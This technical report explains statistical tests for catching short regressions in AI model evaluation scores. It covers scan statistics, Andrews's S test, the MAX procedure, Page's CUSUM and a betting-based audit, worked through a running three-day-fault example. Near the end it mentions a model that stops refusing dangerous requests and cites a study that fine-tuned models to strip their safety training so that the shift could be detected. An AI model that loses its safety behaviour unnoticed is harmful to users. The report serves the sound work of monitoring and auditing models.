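UDmax is in principle well suited to a brief regression, because two breaks can mark the start and end of the bad period. But it requires a minimum distance between breaks, which Martins and Perron set at 15% of the record. The sup-Wald test similarly excludes dates near the ends of the sample, because they leave too few observations on one side to estimate an average, according to the documentation for Stata's sup-Wald command, *estat sbsingle*. The documentation cites a recommendation of 15% trimming for users with no better information.

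For 80 days of scores, the 15% minimum length is 12 days. The shortest period UDmax can isolate therefore contains the three faulty days and nine healthy ones, so its average drop is 5 points instead of 20. If the noise is known, the difference between those 12 days and the other 68 has an expected z-value of 2.3. Without the minimum length, the test could compare the three faulty days with the other 77, which would raise the expected z-value to 4.9.

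The fault also inflates the noise estimate, σ̂. Within the 12-day segment, the faulty days are still 15 points below the segment's average and the healthy days 5 points above it. After UDmax subtracts the segment averages, about 78% of the variation that the fault adds to the record remains and goes into σ̂. UDmax's advantage for lasting changes therefore largely disappears for a three-day drop.

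Sup-Wald is also limited by allowing only one break. If the fault is in the middle of the record, as in the running example, any side of a split that contains faulty days also contains at least 37 healthy ones, so the expected z-value is below 1 at every permitted date. One break could separate a fault on the last three days, but trimming rules out that break. The latest permitted split leaves 12 days on the right, so the expected z-value is again 2.3 instead of 4.9.

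A team can reduce the trimming to as little as 1% in Stata, although the critical value then rises because the test searches more dates and the estimates near the edges are noisier. Stata can also average the statistic over all the dates instead of taking the largest value. According to the documentation, averaging is the best choice for small changes. It is a poor choice for brief changes because it brings back the pooling that a local test should avoid.

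### Maximum tests over short blocks

Casini (2018), in *Tests for Forecast Instability and Forecast Failure under a Continuous Record Asymptotic*, designed a test specifically for short episodes of forecast failure. Casini argues that the length of a failure need not be related to how long the forecasts worked. For example, a method might do well until 2007, badly until 2012 and well again afterwards. A test that compares the average loss in the two halves of the sample could easily miss the bad years, though a forecaster who had known about them would have reconsidered the method.

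The test first calculates surprise losses, which measure how far the losses in a later period depart from those in a reference period. It then divides the later period into short blocks, averages the surprise losses in each block, and takes the largest difference between block averages. The blocks can be separate or overlapping, and Casini finds that overlapping blocks give more power in samples of realistic size. One version of the statistic divides by an estimate of the long-run variance that Casini builds from the blocks. The self-normalized version doesn't use such an estimate.

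The theory behind Casini's test also differs from that of the fluctuation test. Giacomini and Rossi let the record grow while the window remains a fixed fraction of it. Casini keeps the time span fixed and lets the observations become more frequent, while each block covers a shrinking share of the span. If nothing has changed, the statistic then follows an extreme value distribution, which describes the largest of many random quantities. Casini reports that the false alarm rate stays close to its intended level and that the test is substantially more powerful than earlier ones, especially when the instability is short or comes near the end of the sample.

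An AI team could use the healthy weeks before an update as the reference period. How well the theory applies would depend on how many scores each block contains. A three-day block contains only three scores if the team scores daily, but 72 if it scores hourly. However, hourly scoring doesn't add information by itself. If the team spread its 50 daily tasks over 24 hours, it would run about two an hour, and the three-day average would be as noisy as before.

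### A change that starts and ends

A break test with two breaks allows different levels before, between and after the breaks. In a brief regression, the first and last levels are the same. Statisticians call this pattern an epidemic alternative, since an outbreak also begins and ends. Baron and Malov's model of a transient change has this pattern.

To test for it, a team can compute a z-value for every possible bad period. For the days from a + 1 to b, with a known baseline of 58 and known noise σ,

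z(a, b) = (sum of 58 − score over those days) / (σ√(b − a))

The largest of these values is a scan statistic. An 80-day record has 80 one-day windows, 79 two-day windows and so on, for a total of 80 × 81/2 = 3,240. A team that expects faults to last about three days could scan only the 78 three-day windows. Neither scan requires trimming, and in both the window can match the fault.

If the baseline is unknown but constant, the team can compare each window with the average of all the other days. For a short window, this reduces the expected z-value only slightly, from 4.96 to 4.87 for the three faulty days in the running example.

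A window slightly longer or shorter than the fault also still works reasonably well. If the window is twice or half as long as the fault, its expected z-value is about 29% lower than with an exact fit, because the loss depends on the square root of the ratio of the two lengths.

### The price of searching

With a one-sided threshold of 1.645, each healthy window has a 5% chance of an alarm, so a scan over 78 windows would produce about four alarms on average in a record with no fault. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false alarm probability by the number of windows. It works because the probability that at least one window crosses the threshold is never more than the sum of the separate probabilities, even when the windows overlap.

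The scan tests each of the 78 windows at a significance level of 0.05/78 = 0.00064, which corresponds to a threshold of 3.22 standard deviations below the expected count. A healthy model should pass 87 of the 150 tasks in a three-day window, and the scan raises an alarm at 67 or fewer. Overlapping windows tend to cross the threshold together, so the actual false alarm rate is slightly below 5%.

The three faulty days have an expected z-value of 20 × √3/6.98 = 4.96. They miss the threshold only if noise lowers this value by more than 1.74, so the power is about 96%. The one-sided test on the 80-day average had 25% power for the same drop. Both figures assume the noise level is known.

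A larger search needs a higher threshold, as the table shows for the same three-day fault. Power here means the chance that the window matching the fault crosses the threshold.

| Search | Windows | Threshold | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right three days, known in advance | 1 | 1.645 | nearly 100% |
| All three-day windows in 80 days | 78 | 3.22 | 96% |
| All three-day windows in 365 days | 363 | 3.64 | 91% |
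| All windows of 1 to 10 days in 80 days | 755 | 3.82 | 87% |
| All windows in 80 days | 3,240 | 4.17 | 79% |

The threshold rises slowly because the probability that a normal variable exceeds u shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−u²/2). To keep the total probability across N windows constant, u² must grow by about 2 ln N. Searching 3,240 windows instead of 78, or 42 times as many, raises the threshold only from 3.22 to 4.17.

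But the first step, from one window to 78, makes small faults much harder to detect. A drop of 4 points for three days has an expected z-value of 0.99, and the z-value for the matching window exceeds 3.22 only about 1% of the time. The scan would raise an alarm somewhere in the record more often than that, but nearly all of those alarms would be false ones on other days. To find a three-day drop of 4 points as reliably as one of 20, the team would need 25 times as many tasks, or 1,250 a day.

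Short windows solve most of the problem with the noise estimate. If the team estimates σ from the whole record, including the bad days, using the Bartlett estimator with M = 8, the scan over three-day windows has about 77% power, compared with about 12% for the one-sided mean test. This again treats the variance estimate as equal to its expected value. Deeper faults also don't become harder to detect. When the window matches the fault and the record is long, the z-value for a very deep drop approaches a limit of at least √(T/m). For three days out of 80, that is 5.2, well above the threshold.

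Dependence between days is a greater danger. In the earlier example, where each day's noise had a correlation of 0.3 with the next day's, the variance of a three-day average is 1.4 times what it would be for independent days. If the team ignored this and kept the threshold at 3.22, the Bonferroni bound on the false alarm probability would rise from 5% to about 25%. A small error in the estimated noise level affects a scan more than a single test because the scan's threshold is farther out in the tail.

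### When the whole-period average is better

The test on the average responds to the size of the drop times its duration, divided by the square root of the period. The scan responds to the size of the drop times the square root of its duration, but it has to exceed a threshold that grows with the search:

- Mean test: compare mθ/(σ√T) with 1.645.
- Scan over N windows: compare θ√m/σ with a threshold whose square grows by about 2 ln N.

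Doubling a fault's duration therefore doubles the mean test's expected statistic but raises the scan's by only 41%. The table shows the smallest drop each method detects 80% of the time with 50 tasks a day over 80 days, assuming a known baseline and known noise. The last column gives the smallest drop a team could detect if it knew the fault's dates in advance.

| Duration of fault | Mean test | Scan of all windows | Dates known |
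|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | impossible | 35 points | 17 points |
| 3 days | 52 points | 20 points | 10 points |
| 10 days | 16 points | 11 points | 5.5 points |
| 20 days | 7.8 points | 7.8 points | 3.9 points |
| 40 days | 3.9 points | 5.5 points | 2.7 points |
| 80 days | 1.9 points | 3.9 points | 1.9 points |

The mean test can't reach 80% power for a one-day fault because the fault would have to cause a drop of 155 points. The mean test and the full scan perform equally well when the fault lasts about 20 days, a quarter of the record. For a 365-day record, they perform equally well at about 71 days, or 19%. A 4-point decline has to last about 39 days for the mean test to find it 80% of the time and about 76 days for the full scan to do so, so a team relying on the scan alone would be slow to notice small, lasting declines.

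Iacone and colleagues recommend treating the Diebold–Mariano and fluctuation tests as complementary, and the same reasoning supports running the scan alongside the mean test. If a team splits its 5% false alarm budget equally between the mean test and the full scan, the scan's power to detect the three-day fault falls only from 79% to 74%.

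## Tests for a drop of only a few observations

The scan's threshold comes from the normal distribution, so its false alarm rate is right only if the team has correctly estimated the noise and the correlation between days. Two procedures from econometrics use data from the healthy days to set the threshold instead. A team can use the S test if it knows when a fault might have occurred, and the MAX procedure otherwise. Both can detect a drop that lasts a single day.

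### The S test for a known date

Andrews (2003), in *End‐of‐Sample Instability Tests*, designed the S test for changes that may affect as few as one observation. The Chow test, from 1960, addresses the same problem, but Andrews points out that it requires independent, normally distributed errors, however long the rest of the record is. An average over many days is approximately normal whatever the distribution of the daily scores, but a test for a one-day drop can't rely on this because it depends on a single day's score.

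Iacone and colleagues apply the S test to loss differentials. For one suspect day in a record of T days, it has four steps:

1. Subtract the average of all T days from the suspect day's value and square the result. This is the statistic, S.
2. For each of the other days, subtract the average of the remaining days, leaving out both that day and the suspect day, and square the result.
3. Find the value that only 5% of these T − 1 squares exceed.
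4. Reject the null hypothesis if S is larger than this value.

Step 2 leaves each day out of its own average because a day always lies closer to an average that includes it, so including it would make the healthy days look less variable than they are.

In an 80-day record, S passes the threshold if no more than three of the other 79 squares are larger. If nothing happened on the suspect day, it is about as likely as any other day to rank in the top four, so the false alarm rate is about 4/80, or 5%.

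When the suspect period lasts several days, the team adds up its residuals (the differences from the average) before squaring, and does the same for every healthy run of the same length. In the running example, there are 38 three-day runs before the fault and 35 after it. The total for a healthy run has a standard deviation of about 12 points, so about 5% of these totals differ from zero by more than 24 points. The three faulty days should fall a total of 58 points below the 80-day average. The S test therefore detects them more than 99% of the time, compared with 96% for the scan over three-day windows, which has to search for the date.

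The S test also works well when days are correlated, because the healthy runs contain the same correlation as the suspect run. In Iacone and colleagues' simulations with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring observations, its false alarm rate was 5.0% for one suspect period and 6.2% for three. The fluctuation test raised more false alarms on the same data.

The suspect period needs to be short compared with the record. The 73 healthy runs in the example overlap, and at most 25 can be chosen without overlapping. For a ten-day fault, that number would fall to seven, too few to estimate a 5% threshold reliably.

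### Where the date comes from

An operator's release log records when each new version, system prompt or server configuration went live. If a release causes a fault, the log gives a date to test that doesn't depend on the scores. This independence is essential because the S test will almost always reject on a day picked for having the most extreme score, even if nothing has changed.

An outside customer usually has no such log, since providers can change a hosted model without notice. Even the operator's log is incomplete, because a hardware failure might not appear in it and a fault may begin some days after the release that caused it.

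Testing more releases also requires more healthy days for comparison. A team that tests 20 releases and wants a 5% false alarm rate overall can allow each test a rate of only 0.25%. With N comparison values, the lowest possible rate for one test is about 1/(N + 1), or 1.25% with 79 healthy days. The team would need 399 healthy days to reach 0.25%.

### The MAX procedure for an unknown date

*Real-time detection of regimes of predictability in the US equity premium* (Harvey, Leybourne and colleagues, 2021) describes the MAX procedure, which is designed to detect short periods in which stock returns become predictable. It computes a statistic over short windows and raises an alarm if the largest value in a monitoring period exceeds the largest in an earlier training period. Iacone and colleagues simplify the procedure by using the squared loss differential at each date.

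The false alarm rate follows from a counting argument. Suppose that the training period has N values, the monitoring period has k, and nothing has changed. If the values are independent and there are no ties, each of the N + k values is equally likely to be the largest. The procedure raises an alarm exactly when the largest value is one of the k new ones, so the probability of a false alarm is

k/(N + k)

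This is the monitoring period's share of the total. Harvey and colleagues prove that the result also holds for dependent values if the record is long and the dependence weakens as values get farther apart.

A team that only cares about declines can compare one new day with 99 past days and raise an alarm when the new day has fewer passes than any of them. This rule has a false alarm rate of 1/100, or 1%, and the team doesn't need to know the noise level or the shape of the distribution. With 50 tasks a day, the rule detects a single day with a 38% pass rate about 58% of the time.

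The chance of a false alarm rises as monitoring continues. With the same 99 training days, it is 4.8% after five days of monitoring, 23% after 30 and 48% after 90. Keeping it at 5% requires 19 training days for every monitored day, so monitoring a 90-day quarter would require 1,710 healthy days, or more than four and a half years. Scoring every hour doesn't help, because it multiplies the numbers of training and monitored values by the same factor.

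Adding each day without an alarm to the training period does not help, as Astill, Harvey and colleagues (2018) explain in *Real-Time Monitoring for Explosive Financial Bubbles*. As long as there has been no alarm, none of the new values has exceeded the old maximum, so adding them does not change the maximum.

In the running example, a team could train on days 1 to 40 and start monitoring on day 41. If it flagged any day with fewer passes than every training day, it would detect the fault by day 43 about 94% of the time. But if it continued to day 80, the nominal false alarm rate would reach 40/80, or 50%. For a finished record with well-understood noise, the scan is much better because its 5% false alarm rate covers all 80 days.

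Applying MAX to three-day totals, which is closer to Harvey and colleagues' original design, increases its power. With 99 training days, the test would detect a three-day fault about 99% of the time from the first total made up only of new days, with a false alarm rate of about 1%. However, the team would have to wait until the third day for that total.

### Simulated power for one and three periods

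Iacone and colleagues ran both procedures on the same 80-observation records they used for the Diebold–Mariano and fluctuation tests. The shock came at the end of each record, and MAX used the first 76 observations for training and the last four for monitoring. The table gives the rejection rates for the two-sided versions, with differences and shocks measured in standard deviations of the noise.

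| Lasting difference | Shock | S, 1 period | MAX, 1 period | S, 3 periods | MAX, 3 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.3% | 5.2% | 5.5% | 5.2% |
| 0 | 1.6 | 31.5% | 18.5% | 72.3% | 39.3% |
| 0 | 3.9 | 96.2% | 88.0% | 100% | 99.2% |
| 0 | 9.7 or more | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 4.3% | 5.2% | 5.5% | 5.2% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 4.3% | 5.2% | 5.5% | 5.2% |
| 0.5 | 9.7 or more | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

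Unlike the Diebold–Mariano test, both procedures become more powerful as the shock grows. The S test nearly always detects a one-period shock of 3.9 times the noise, which the Diebold–Mariano test detected about 4% of the time. The S test does better than MAX because it uses the exact date of the shock and adds up the three affected periods, whereas this version of MAX tests them one at a time.

Neither procedure can detect a constant difference. Even if one forecaster is better by a full standard deviation at every date, the rejection rate stays at the false alarm rate. The S test subtracts the average, which removes a constant difference, and in MAX the difference affects the training and monitoring periods equally. An AI team therefore still needs the test on the average to detect a model that was already bad when the record began.

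A longer training period makes a small shock harder for MAX to detect, because the maximum of more values tends to be higher. MAX detected a one-period shock of 1.6 in 25.1% of samples with records of 40 observations, and in 18.5% with records of 80. The effect is small for larger shocks.

### How the drop can distort the S test

The S test results in the table give each suspect day equal weight. Andrews also proposed a version that weights the days to allow for correlation:

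S = (ι′Σ⁻¹U)² / (ι′Σ⁻¹ι)

U is the list of residuals for the suspect days, ι is a list of ones, and Σ is the covariance matrix for a run of that length. The formula gives less weight to days with a larger estimated variance. If the days are independent and equally noisy, S is the square of the scan's z-value.

The team has to estimate Σ, and Andrews's method uses the whole record to do so, including the suspect days. A drop weakens the Diebold–Mariano test by inflating the noise estimate. Inflation alone would not affect Andrews's test, because multiplying Σ by a constant changes S and its threshold by the same factor. But a large drop can also change the weights, so that the affected days count for very little.

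In one setting of Iacone and colleagues' 2024 working paper, estimating Σ from the whole record instead of only the healthy days reduced the power from 99.2% to 71.7%. In their later manuscript, which uses a different simulation, it made almost no difference. The power for the smallest three-period shock was 71.5% with the whole record and 72.5% with the healthy part, and for all larger shocks it was 100% with both.

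The different types of shock probably explain this. In the working paper, the shock made one forecaster's errors more variable, so some of the affected periods had large loss differentials and others had small ones. If the weight moves to a period with a small differential, the test misses the shock. In the later simulation, all three periods shifted by the same amount, so it matters less which one gets the weight.

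The S test can miss a large shock when Σ is estimated from the whole record, as it did with the COVID-19 data. For the first three quarters of 2020, the test statistic was only 0.21, below the threshold of 1.92. It was far above the threshold with equal weights (7,576 against 10.9) and with Σ estimated from the earlier quarters (3,060 against 3.6). The whole-record estimate probably failed because the largest disruption came in the second and third quarters, so most of the weight went to the relatively normal first quarter. MAX detected the shock because the largest absolute loss differential was 96.8 in 2020, compared with 6.0 in the training period.

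An AI team could run into this problem if it tests from a release date but the fault began a day later. Suppose it tests days 78 to 80, but the 20-point drop affects only days 79 and 80. I calculated the effect by averaging the covariances over all 78 three-day runs in the record and treating the estimate as equal to its expected value. The contaminated weights reduce the power from about 89% to 83% with 50 tasks a day, and from nearly 100% to about 70% with 5,000. The loss is greater with 5,000 tasks because the drop is much larger compared with the noise.

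The remedy is to estimate Σ from healthy days only or to use equal weights. Iacone and colleagues conclude from their simulations that equal weights are robust and simple.

### Do AI scores meet the assumptions?

The S test requires the healthy days to be strictly stationary, meaning that the distribution of scores, including their spread, stays the same over time. This is a stronger condition than the Diebold–Mariano test needs, because the S test uses the scores from healthy days directly as the distribution for a normal day. MAX makes a similar assumption. A moving baseline or a change in the number of tasks violates it. If a team with 99 past days of 50 tasks runs only 10 tasks on the next day, the chance that a healthy model scores below all 99 is about 13%, instead of the 1% expected with 50 tasks.

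Dividing each deviation by the binomial noise for that day's number of tasks would largely correct this. Astill and colleagues' 2018 simulations support the general idea. When they tripled the standard deviation of the noise at the start of monitoring, the false alarm rate hardly changed. However, their statistic divides by a measure of the variation within each window, while Iacone and colleagues use raw squared differences, which don't adjust for noise.

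Old faults in the training period are a serious problem for MAX, because one very bad day can set the threshold. If one of the 99 training days was an unnoticed fault at 38%, the chance of detecting another such day falls from about 58% to 37%. An old fault affects the S test at the 5% level less, because about five of the 99 comparison values lie above its threshold anyway.

Harvey and colleagues simulated this problem by adding a short episode of predictability to the training period. The false alarm rate fell from about 10% to 5%, and the detection rate generally fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. Astill, Harvey and colleagues (2021), in *CUSUM-Based Monitoring for Explosive Episodes in Financial Data*, also found a substantial loss of power. When they monitored Bitcoin's price during two periods in 2017, the maximum rule raised no alarm in either, while two rules based on accumulated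 price changes raised alarms in both. An earlier episode in the training data may partly explain the miss in the second period. But the maximum rule was also weaker in their simulations with clean training data and episodes of 25 observations, so it is a poor choice for longer faults.

Pass rates are also discrete, which leads to ties. The theory for the S test requires a continuous distribution near the threshold, and the counting argument for MAX requires a single largest value. With 50 tasks a day, the rule that compares one new day with 99 past days has an actual false alarm rate of about 0.7% and a power of 58% if a tie doesn't count as an alarm, or about 1.4% and 68% if it does. Ties are more common with fewer tasks or with a check the model almost always passes.

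Finally, squaring removes the direction of the change, so a day 20 points above the baseline produces the same statistic as a day 20 points below it. An improvement can therefore raise an alarm, and a lucky day in the training period can hide a later fault. Squaring can also hide a reversal between two models. If a new version is usually 10 points better than the old one and a fault makes it 10 points worse, the squared difference stays at 100. A team looking for regressions should subtract the usual difference first and then use a one-sided test. Harvey and colleagues' own version of MAX is one-sided.

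### Leaving the bad days out of the average

Iacone and colleagues advise leaving unstable periods out of the pooled comparison. This suits a choice between two models for normal conditions, but they also note that crises are often the most important periods to forecast because the risk of catastrophic errors is greater.

The same is true of safety monitoring. If a model stops refusing dangerous requests for three days, its good behaviour during the rest of the quarter doesn't undo the harm. A safety monitor must report the excluded days separately, with their dates, the size of the drop and an estimate of how many users it affected. In the running example, the 150 tasks on the faulty days should produce 30 more failures than usual. If real traffic suffered the same drop, a service with a million requests a day would have about 600,000 extra failures over those days.

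The team should also publish the average with and without the excluded days, because exclusion can make a model look better than it is. Leaving out the three worst days of a healthy 80-day record would raise the average by about 0.6 points, or three quarters of its standard error. If the team did this for only one of two equally good models, that model would appear superior. To avoid this bias, the team should set the exclusion rule before it sees the scores and, when comparing two models, remove the same dates from both records.

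## Raising an alarm as the scores arrive

A live monitor has to decide after each score whether to raise an alarm. Xie argues for treating language-model monitoring as online change-point detection, with a threshold chosen to limit false alarms. The article is a position paper without an experiment, and it recommends rules for detecting persistent departures from the baseline. A brief regression can end before there is enough evidence to trigger such a rule.

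### Two procedures called CUSUM

CUSUM is short for cumulative sum, and the name covers two procedures that behave very differently when a drop is short. The retrospective CUSUM needs a finished record of T scores. For each date k, it compares the sum of the first k scores, Sₖ, with the share of the total that those k days would have if the level never changed:

K = the largest value over k of |Sₖ − (k/T)·S_T| / (σ√T)

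In a long record with no change, K exceeds 1.36 only 5% of the time.

The fault in the running example removes 60 points in total, or 0.96 in units of σ√T. It also lowers the full-sample average, so about half of the loss appears as a deviation before the fault and half as a deviation after it. The fault therefore shifts the CUSUM by at most 0.48 at any date, though the largest shift would be 0.92 for a fault in the first or last three days. Neither shift is enough for reliable detection, because K averages about 0.87 from noise alone in a long healthy record. The retrospective CUSUM behaves like a global test because it measures every deviation from the full-sample mean.

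A running total that starts on day 1 and never resets has a similar weakness. *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM statistics* (2021) explains that such a total averages the data after a change with all the data before it. In the example, the total's expected z-value is 1.3 on day 43. If the fault had come on the first three days, the expected z-value would have been 5.0 on day 3.

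The statistician E. S. Page proposed the other procedure in 1954. Page's CUSUM keeps a running total of bad deviations that can't fall below zero:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is the day's shortfall in standard units, (58 − score)/6.98, and k is now a constant called the allowance. The total starts at zero, and the team raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold h. An average healthy day subtracts k, so the total keeps returning to zero and months of good scores can't offset a bad week.

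*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, recommends an allowance of half the shift that the team wants to detect quickly. This follows from the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a score during a fault divided by its probability on a healthy day. If the noise is normal and a fault lowers scores by δ standard deviations, the logarithm of this ratio is δ(x − δ/2), where x is how many standard deviations the day's score falls below the healthy mean. A day therefore counts as evidence of the fault only if x exceeds δ/2.

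With that allowance, Page's total is proportional to the largest sum of log-likelihood ratios over all possible start dates, provided the sum is positive, so one addition a day is enough to check every start date. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* shows that the alarm comes at the same time even if the statistic also allows for faults that have already ended, because maximizing over end dates only brings earlier values of the total into the comparison. For a finished record, *Practical properties of the CUSUM process* (2025) tests for a temporary change by comparing the highest value the total reached with a threshold that limits the probability of a false alarm over the whole record.

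### The running example by hand

A common setting is an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5. The 20-point drop is 2.87 standard deviations, so each faulty day adds 2.37 to the total. If the total is zero on day 40 and every score equals its expected value, the calculation is as follows:

| Day | Pass rate | x | Page's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 58% | 0 | 0 |
| 41 | 38% | 2.87 | 2.37 |
| 42 | 38% | 2.87 | 4.73 |
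| 43 | 38% | 2.87 | 7.10 |
| 44 | 58% | 0 | 6.60 |

The alarm comes on day 43. On day 42, the total is 0.27 short of the threshold, so slightly different noise could have triggered the alarm a day earlier. With normal noise, the alarm comes by day 42 about 54% of the time and by day 43 about 92% of the time.

The total also gives an estimate of the drop. The textbook's formula divides the total by the number of consecutive days it has been above zero, then adds the allowance. On day 43 this is 0.5 + 7.10/3 = 2.87 standard deviations, or 20 points. After the alarm, the team should reset the total to zero. Otherwise it would stay above 5 until day 47, four days after the service recovered.

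A 4-point drop is only 0.57 standard deviations, so each faulty day adds 0.07 and the total after three days is 0.22. The chance of an alarm during those three days is about 1%, compared with 0.3% for three healthy days. If the drop lasted, the alarm would take about 29 days on average and would depend largely on noise pushing the total over the threshold.

### Average run lengths and other charts

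The average run length, or mean wait for an alarm, should be long when nothing has changed and short after a change. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares Page's CUSUM with two other control charts, which are rules for monitoring a process against fixed limits. A Shewhart chart judges each observation separately, here with limits of three standard deviations. An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) mixes each new observation with the previous average:

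zₜ = λxₜ + (1 − λ)zₜ₋₁

The table gives the textbook's average run lengths for charts that detect shifts in either direction. The CUSUM uses an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5, and the EWMA uses λ = 0.2.

| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart | Page's CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
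| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 1.02 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

The CUSUM and the EWMA detect small lasting shifts much sooner than the Shewhart chart, but the Shewhart chart detects large ones sooner. According to the textbook, practitioners often run a Shewhart chart and a CUSUM together for this reason.

A chart that looks only for declines has about half as many false alarms, so the CUSUM's run length without a change doubles to about 930 days. The next table compares how rules with this false alarm rate perform on the three-day fault. The percentages are approximate and assume normal noise and a known baseline.

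| Rule | Alarm on day 41 | By day 42 | By day 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shewhart, limit 3.07 | 42% | 66% | 80% |
| Page's CUSUM, allowance 0.5, threshold 5 | 6% | 54% | 92% |
| Page's CUSUM, allowance 1.43, threshold 1.78 | 38% | 82% | 94% |
| EWMA, λ = 0.2 | 11% | 56% | 90% |
| Three-day moving sum, limit 3.02 | 8% | 62% | 98% |

The moving sum performs best by day 43 because its window matches the fault exactly. It is slow on the first day because two of the three scores in its window are from before the fault. The Shewhart chart is best for a one-day fault but less effective for longer ones because it never combines evidence from different days. Setting the CUSUM's allowance to half the expected drop, 1.43, makes it much faster on days 41 and 42 but less sensitive to small, lasting declines.

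The Page–Hinkley test, which many software packages use to detect drift, is a version of Page's CUSUM that measures deviations from the average of all scores so far. This is convenient when the team has no baseline, but a fault lowers the average it is measured against. The effect is small on day 43, reducing the expected total from 7.10 to 6.69. But if the fault came on days 4 to 6, the expected total would reach only 3.8, well below the threshold.

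The textbook also describes a head start, which sets the total to h/2 instead of zero after a restart. A team could do this at each release. If the fault in the example began with a release, the expected total would be 4.87 on the first day and 7.23 on the second, passing h a day earlier than without the head start. For a lasting shift of one standard deviation, the head start shortens the two-sided chart's average delay from 10.4 observations to 6.35, while the average number of observations before a false alarm falls only from 465 to 430.

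That small decrease is for a single restart. It implies a 7.5% chance of an early false alarm, or roughly 4% for a chart that detects only declines. At the 4% rate, a team that ships a release every week would get about two extra false alarms a year.

### Why a short average delay is the wrong aim

The aim in the classical theory is to minimize the average detection delay. Gary Lorden formulated a worst-case version of this aim in 1971, and George Moustakides proved in 1986 that Page's CUSUM achieves it exactly for any required run length. But both assumed that the change lasts.

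A rule with a shorter average delay can be worse at catching brief faults. Suppose one rule always raises an alarm on the fourth day of a lasting fault, while another does so on the first day half the time and on the ninth day otherwise. Their average delays are four and five days. If the fault lasts only three days, the first rule never raises an alarm in time, while the second does so half the time.

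Including missed faults in the average delay can make it depend more on the false alarm rate than on how quickly the rule responds to a fault. After a miss, the next alarm is usually a false one, about 930 days later with the settings above, so missing 5% of faults would add about 46 days to the average.

*Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* instead maximizes the probability of an alarm before the change ends, given no earlier alarm. In the example, extending the deadline by a day raises the detection rate of Page's CUSUM from about 92% to 94%, because its running total is still high on day 44.

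The paper also replaces the average run length as the measure of false alarms. It limits the probability of a false alarm in any m consecutive observations, given that there has been none before, because an average can hide periods with many false alarms. For example, a rule that does nothing for 1,000 days and then raises an alarm each day with probability one half has an average run length above 1,000, but it cannot detect a regression during those 1,000 days and often raises false alarms afterward.

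For many ordinary rules, including Page's CUSUM, the wait for a false alarm has approximately a geometric distribution, in which the daily probability is constant. The two measures are then interchangeable. To keep the probability of a false alarm over m days at α, the average run length must be

1 / (1 − (1 − α)^(1/m))

A 5% limit over 80 days requires a run length of about 1,560 days. The 930-day setting gives 8.2%.

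The paper compares four rules on simulated shifts of one standard deviation that last 5 to 10 observations, with every duration weighted equally. A window-limited CUSUM tests only start dates in the last 10 observations. The moving sums cover five observations, and the adjusted version can also raise an alarm before its first window is full. The table shows each rule's probability of detecting the shift before it ends, for the least favourable start date.

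| Rule | 5% false alarms per 10 observations | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page's CUSUM | 63% | 37% | 13% |
| Window-limited CUSUM | 64% | 40% | 17% |
| Moving sum | 62% | 38% | 16% |
| Adjusted moving sum | 66% | 42% | 17% |

The rules differ little when the team tolerates frequent false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the window-limited CUSUM detects only 6% of shifts, compared with 3% for Page's CUSUM. The simulations also support setting the window to the longest plausible shift duration for a window-limited CUSUM and to the shortest for a moving sum.

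With a moving sum, the team also doesn't need to guess the size of the drop. The threshold for detecting a shift in the mean of normally distributed data doesn't depend on that size, as Noonan (2021) points out in *Online change-point detection for a transient change*. According to *Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points* (2021), moving sums should come close to the highest possible detection probability whatever the drop's size, provided the window matches its duration.

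Tajer and Heydari (2026), in *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*, study what happens when the deadline is very short. If only an alarm on the first affected observation counts, the Shewhart chart is exactly optimal. For a longer deadline, they derive a rule that adds up the likelihood ratios for the start dates that could still lead to an alarm in time. With two observations and likelihood ratios ℓ, the statistic is

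ℓₜ + ℓₜ·ℓₜ₋₁

The first term is the evidence that the fault began today, and the second is the evidence that it began yesterday. The threshold also varies with the latest evidence, because a high score today may count for more when combined with tomorrow's.

They simulated a shift of one standard deviation with a deadline of two observations and an average run length near 100. Their rule detected the shift in time in 19.2% of runs, compared with 17.6% for the Shewhart chart and 9.9% for Page's CUSUM. With a run length near 20, all three detected it in 43% to 46% of runs. These results are for the least favourable start date they tried. Their theory assumes independent scores with known distributions before and during the fault.

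Tajer and Heydari also give a rough guide to how long a fault must last for reliable detection. The number of observations should exceed the logarithm of the required run length divided by the average log-likelihood ratio per observation during the fault. For normal noise, that average is δ²/2. With a required run length of 930, the logarithm is 6.8. A 20-point drop has an average of 4.1 per day, so it must last 1.7 days, while a 4-point drop must last about 42 days. A three-day fault must be about 15 points deep. The guide is derived in the limit of very large run lengths, and detection is still far from certain for faults close to the threshold.

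### Testing by betting

A different approach controls the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long monitoring continues. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to models that an auditor can reach only through an interface. The test is based on an imaginary bettor who starts with one unit of money and bets that the model has changed.

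For each prompt, the auditor gets an answer from the original model and one from the current model. A scoring function rates both answers between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network φ, trained on earlier batches, turns the ratings b and b′ into a bet, which multiplies the bettor's wealth by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

The tolerance ε allows for changes too small to matter. If the change is within the tolerance, no bet makes money on average, so the expected wealth never exceeds 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. An auditor who accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm can therefore check the wealth after every batch and raise an alarm when it reaches 20.

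Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral to remove their safety training, making ten corrupted versions of each. With up to 2,000 prompts per run, the test detected even the corrupted Llama versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time. The false alarm rate stayed below 5% when both sets of answers came from the same model with different random seeds.

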